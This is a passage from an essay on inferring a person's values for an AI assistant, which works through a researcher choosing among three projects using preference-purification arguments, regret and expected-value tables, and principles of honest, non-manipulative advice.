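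Bernheim and Rangel's test makes it hard to justify the alternative of discarding the 14 choices just because credit influenced them. The test separates an option's features, which would stay the same if another person made the decision, from the conditions under which someone chooses. A car is red whoever picks it, and Lena would get the recognition from project B even if her assistant had picked it for her. By this test, recognition is part of what she is choosing, so a designer can't treat it as an irrelevant influence like a default setting or the time of day.

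They also give no special weight to choices about which choices should count. Such a choice is one more choice, and choices alone cannot justify ranking it above the others. Lena's disavowal would therefore not decide the matter. They are sceptical about following whatever someone does most often, because the count depends on how we divide up the situations, and people may decide best under unusual conditions. For example, if Lena saw reliable patient figures only in the six cases, those six could be better evidence than the other 14.

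Other economists go further and try to work out what people would have chosen without errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They describe an experiment in which students given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

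Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, so correcting all of Joe's errors might not reveal a hidden preference.

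The same could be true of Lena. Even if she made no mistakes, there might be no exact number of patients she would trade for a unit of recognition. The figure of 8 might then be only a convenient summary of her record. Infante and colleagues don't object to making untidy data fit a model in this way, as long as nobody claims to have discovered the person's true preferences. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Lena would be making this kind of mistake if she wanted to help as many patients as possible but misread the figures.

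*The econ within or the econ above* defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. If Lena wants only to help as many patients as possible, believes that A would do this, and picks B, her attitudes don't fit together. But she could make them fit by changing her choice, her belief or her goal, and coherence alone doesn't determine which of these an assistant should help her change.

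### One model to predict, another to set the goal

The proposals so far look for a single description of Lena's values. Steiner points out that we want models of people for at least four purposes: to predict what they will do, to choose good actions, to match the way people ordinarily think and talk about each other, and to understand how the mind works. No model can be the best for all of them.

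A system that predicts whether Lena will finish a project needs to be accurate, but its workings don't have to resemble anything she would recognise. A system that drafts a grant application for her should write as she would on a good day. A scientist studying her brain may accept a model that is too slow for practical use. An assistant that asks what she values needs a model that represents values in terms she can understand and correct. Steiner says most research on value learning is about this last purpose, matching ordinary thought and language.

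This suggests using the most accurate model to predict the results of each action and the person's endorsed account to set the goal. Steiner draws a similar distinction between the model an AI uses for planning and the one that best fits how people want it to model them. The assistant can then forecast what Lena will do without deciding between the status pair and the bias pair, and it takes the normative assumption from her own account.

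But the assistant has to translate between the two models. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner places human values at a level of abstraction between biology and population statistics, and warns that an AI trained only to predict will drift below that level. A reader objected that human brains also represent the world differently, yet people learn foreigners' values fairly well. Steiner replied that people do this by learning the concepts the foreigners use, and that two people who agree about every ordinary case can still disagree about an unfamiliar one.

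Even "helping patients" has to be translated into something the model predicts. The accurate model might forecast how many people will receive a drug, while Lena cares about how many recover. An assistant that pursued the forecast figure would serve a goal she never endorsed. The designer can look for such gaps by showing her pairs of cases, one where more people receive the drug and one where more recover, and asking which she prefers.

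### Lena's three projects

The assistant might first look for a project that does reasonably well whether or not recognition counts. One way is to compare each project's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best available score. If only patients count, C has a regret of 10 because it helps 10 fewer patients than A. If recognition counts, C has no regret. Its largest regret is therefore 10, compared with 30 for A and 40 for B, so C is the most cautious choice.

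| Project | Patients helped if finished | Units of recognition | Score if recognition counts | Largest regret | Chance she finishes | Expected patients helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 116 | 30 | 0.5 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 9 | 132 | 40 | 0.9 | 54 |
| C | 90 | 7 | 146 | 10 | 0.85 | 76.5 |

This comparison works only if a point means the same on both scales. None of Lena's choices could show that a patient matters equally to her under the two descriptions, even though both scores are measured in patients. If a designer counted differences on the scale that includes recognition only a quarter as much, A's largest regret would fall to 7.5 and A would become the cautious choice.

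Weighting the two scales by probability has the same problem. If the scales are comparable, C has the higher expected score whenever the chance that recognition counts is above 25 per cent. The earlier estimate of about 85 per cent can't be used for this chance, because it was the probability that credit affects Lena's choices, not that recognition counts.

The assistant can avoid comparing the two standards by using the accurate model to predict what Lena will do and her own standard to evaluate the results. Suppose the model predicts from her past work that she will lose interest when nobody notices what she is doing, and so will finish A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.85. If an unfinished project helps no one, A will help 50 patients on average, B will help 54 and C will help 76.5. By her own standard, Lena should therefore choose C. The assistant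 has used the evidence about credit without treating recognition as one of her goals.

This answer depends on the forecast. If the other figures are right, A becomes the better choice for patients once Lena's chance of finishing it is above 0.765. An estimate of 0.5 based on five successes in ten similar projects would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so A might still be better. The assistant could also try to improve her chances, for example by finding a collaborator. If that raised her chance of finishing A to 0.8, A would help 80 patients on average, more than C.

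The two standards can still disagree after the assistant allows for unfinished projects. Suppose Lena gets the recognition only if she finishes. B then has the highest expected score if a unit of recognition is worth more than about 10.5 patients. An assistant following the predictive standard would recommend B if the best model of Lena gave recognition that much weight. Under the endorsement standard, it would still recommend C, which helps 22.5 more patients on average than B.

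### Acting before anyone settles the dispute

Lena has to answer the funder before anyone settles which standard is right. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should be aligned with norms suited to their social role, such as the role of an assistant, rather than with an individual's preferences. They also argue that the people affected should agree on these norms. Some norms for a good assistant make sense whichever standard is right.

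One is to prefer steps that Lena can reverse. Suppose she could work on A for two months, which would show whether she was going to finish it, while the funder kept C open. Half the time she would finish A and help 100 patients. The other half she would switch to C and help 76.5 on average. This plan would help about 88 patients on average, compared with 76.5 if she committed to C at once. It would be worth trying even if the delay reduced C's benefits, as long as C would then still help more than 53 patients on average. The plan would also give Lena a chance to prove the forecast wrong.

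The assistant should also tell her the real reason for its advice. If it recommends C because it expects her to abandon A, it shouldn't let her think C simply helps more patients. She may know something that changes the forecast, for example that she dropped her last two obscure projects because the funding ran out. She may also dislike relying on credit to keep her going and prefer to take A with a collaborator.

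The assistant also should not exploit the motive covertly. If it found that Lena works harder after messages hinting that a prize committee is watching, sending her such messages for the sake of her patients would be manipulation, even though she endorses the goal. But it could openly offer to arrange public progress reports, because she tends to finish work that other people are following. She could then accept the help as a crutch or decline it.

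Published guidance from AI developers supports much of this. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to people's underlying goals, and to respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. Anthropic also rules out influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind instructions and forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by concealing relevant facts.

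Attending to underlying goals and respecting autonomy can conflict in Lena's case. If the assistant takes recognition to be one of her underlying goals, it has a reason to look for visible projects, but she has said she doesn't want this. It can respect both principles by telling her about the inference and letting her decide. Anthropic also treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That is a form of idealised endorsement, so Carlsmith's question of which kind of reflection counts applies here too.

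Finally, the assistant should give other people's interests their own weight. Suppose Lena's junior colleague will take one of the two projects she leaves, and would finish any project with probability 0.8. The best plan for patients is for her to take C and him to take A, which would help 76.5 + 80 = 156.5 patients on average. But he would get the obscure project because he can be trusted to finish it without much credit, and the same reasoning would give him the obscure project every time. Swapping the two projects would help only 122 patients on average. The assistant should therefore point out the unfairness to Lena and look for remedies that would help more patients than a swap, such as sharing the credit for C with him. Sharing the credit might not reduce the number of patients helped, unless it made her less likely to finish.
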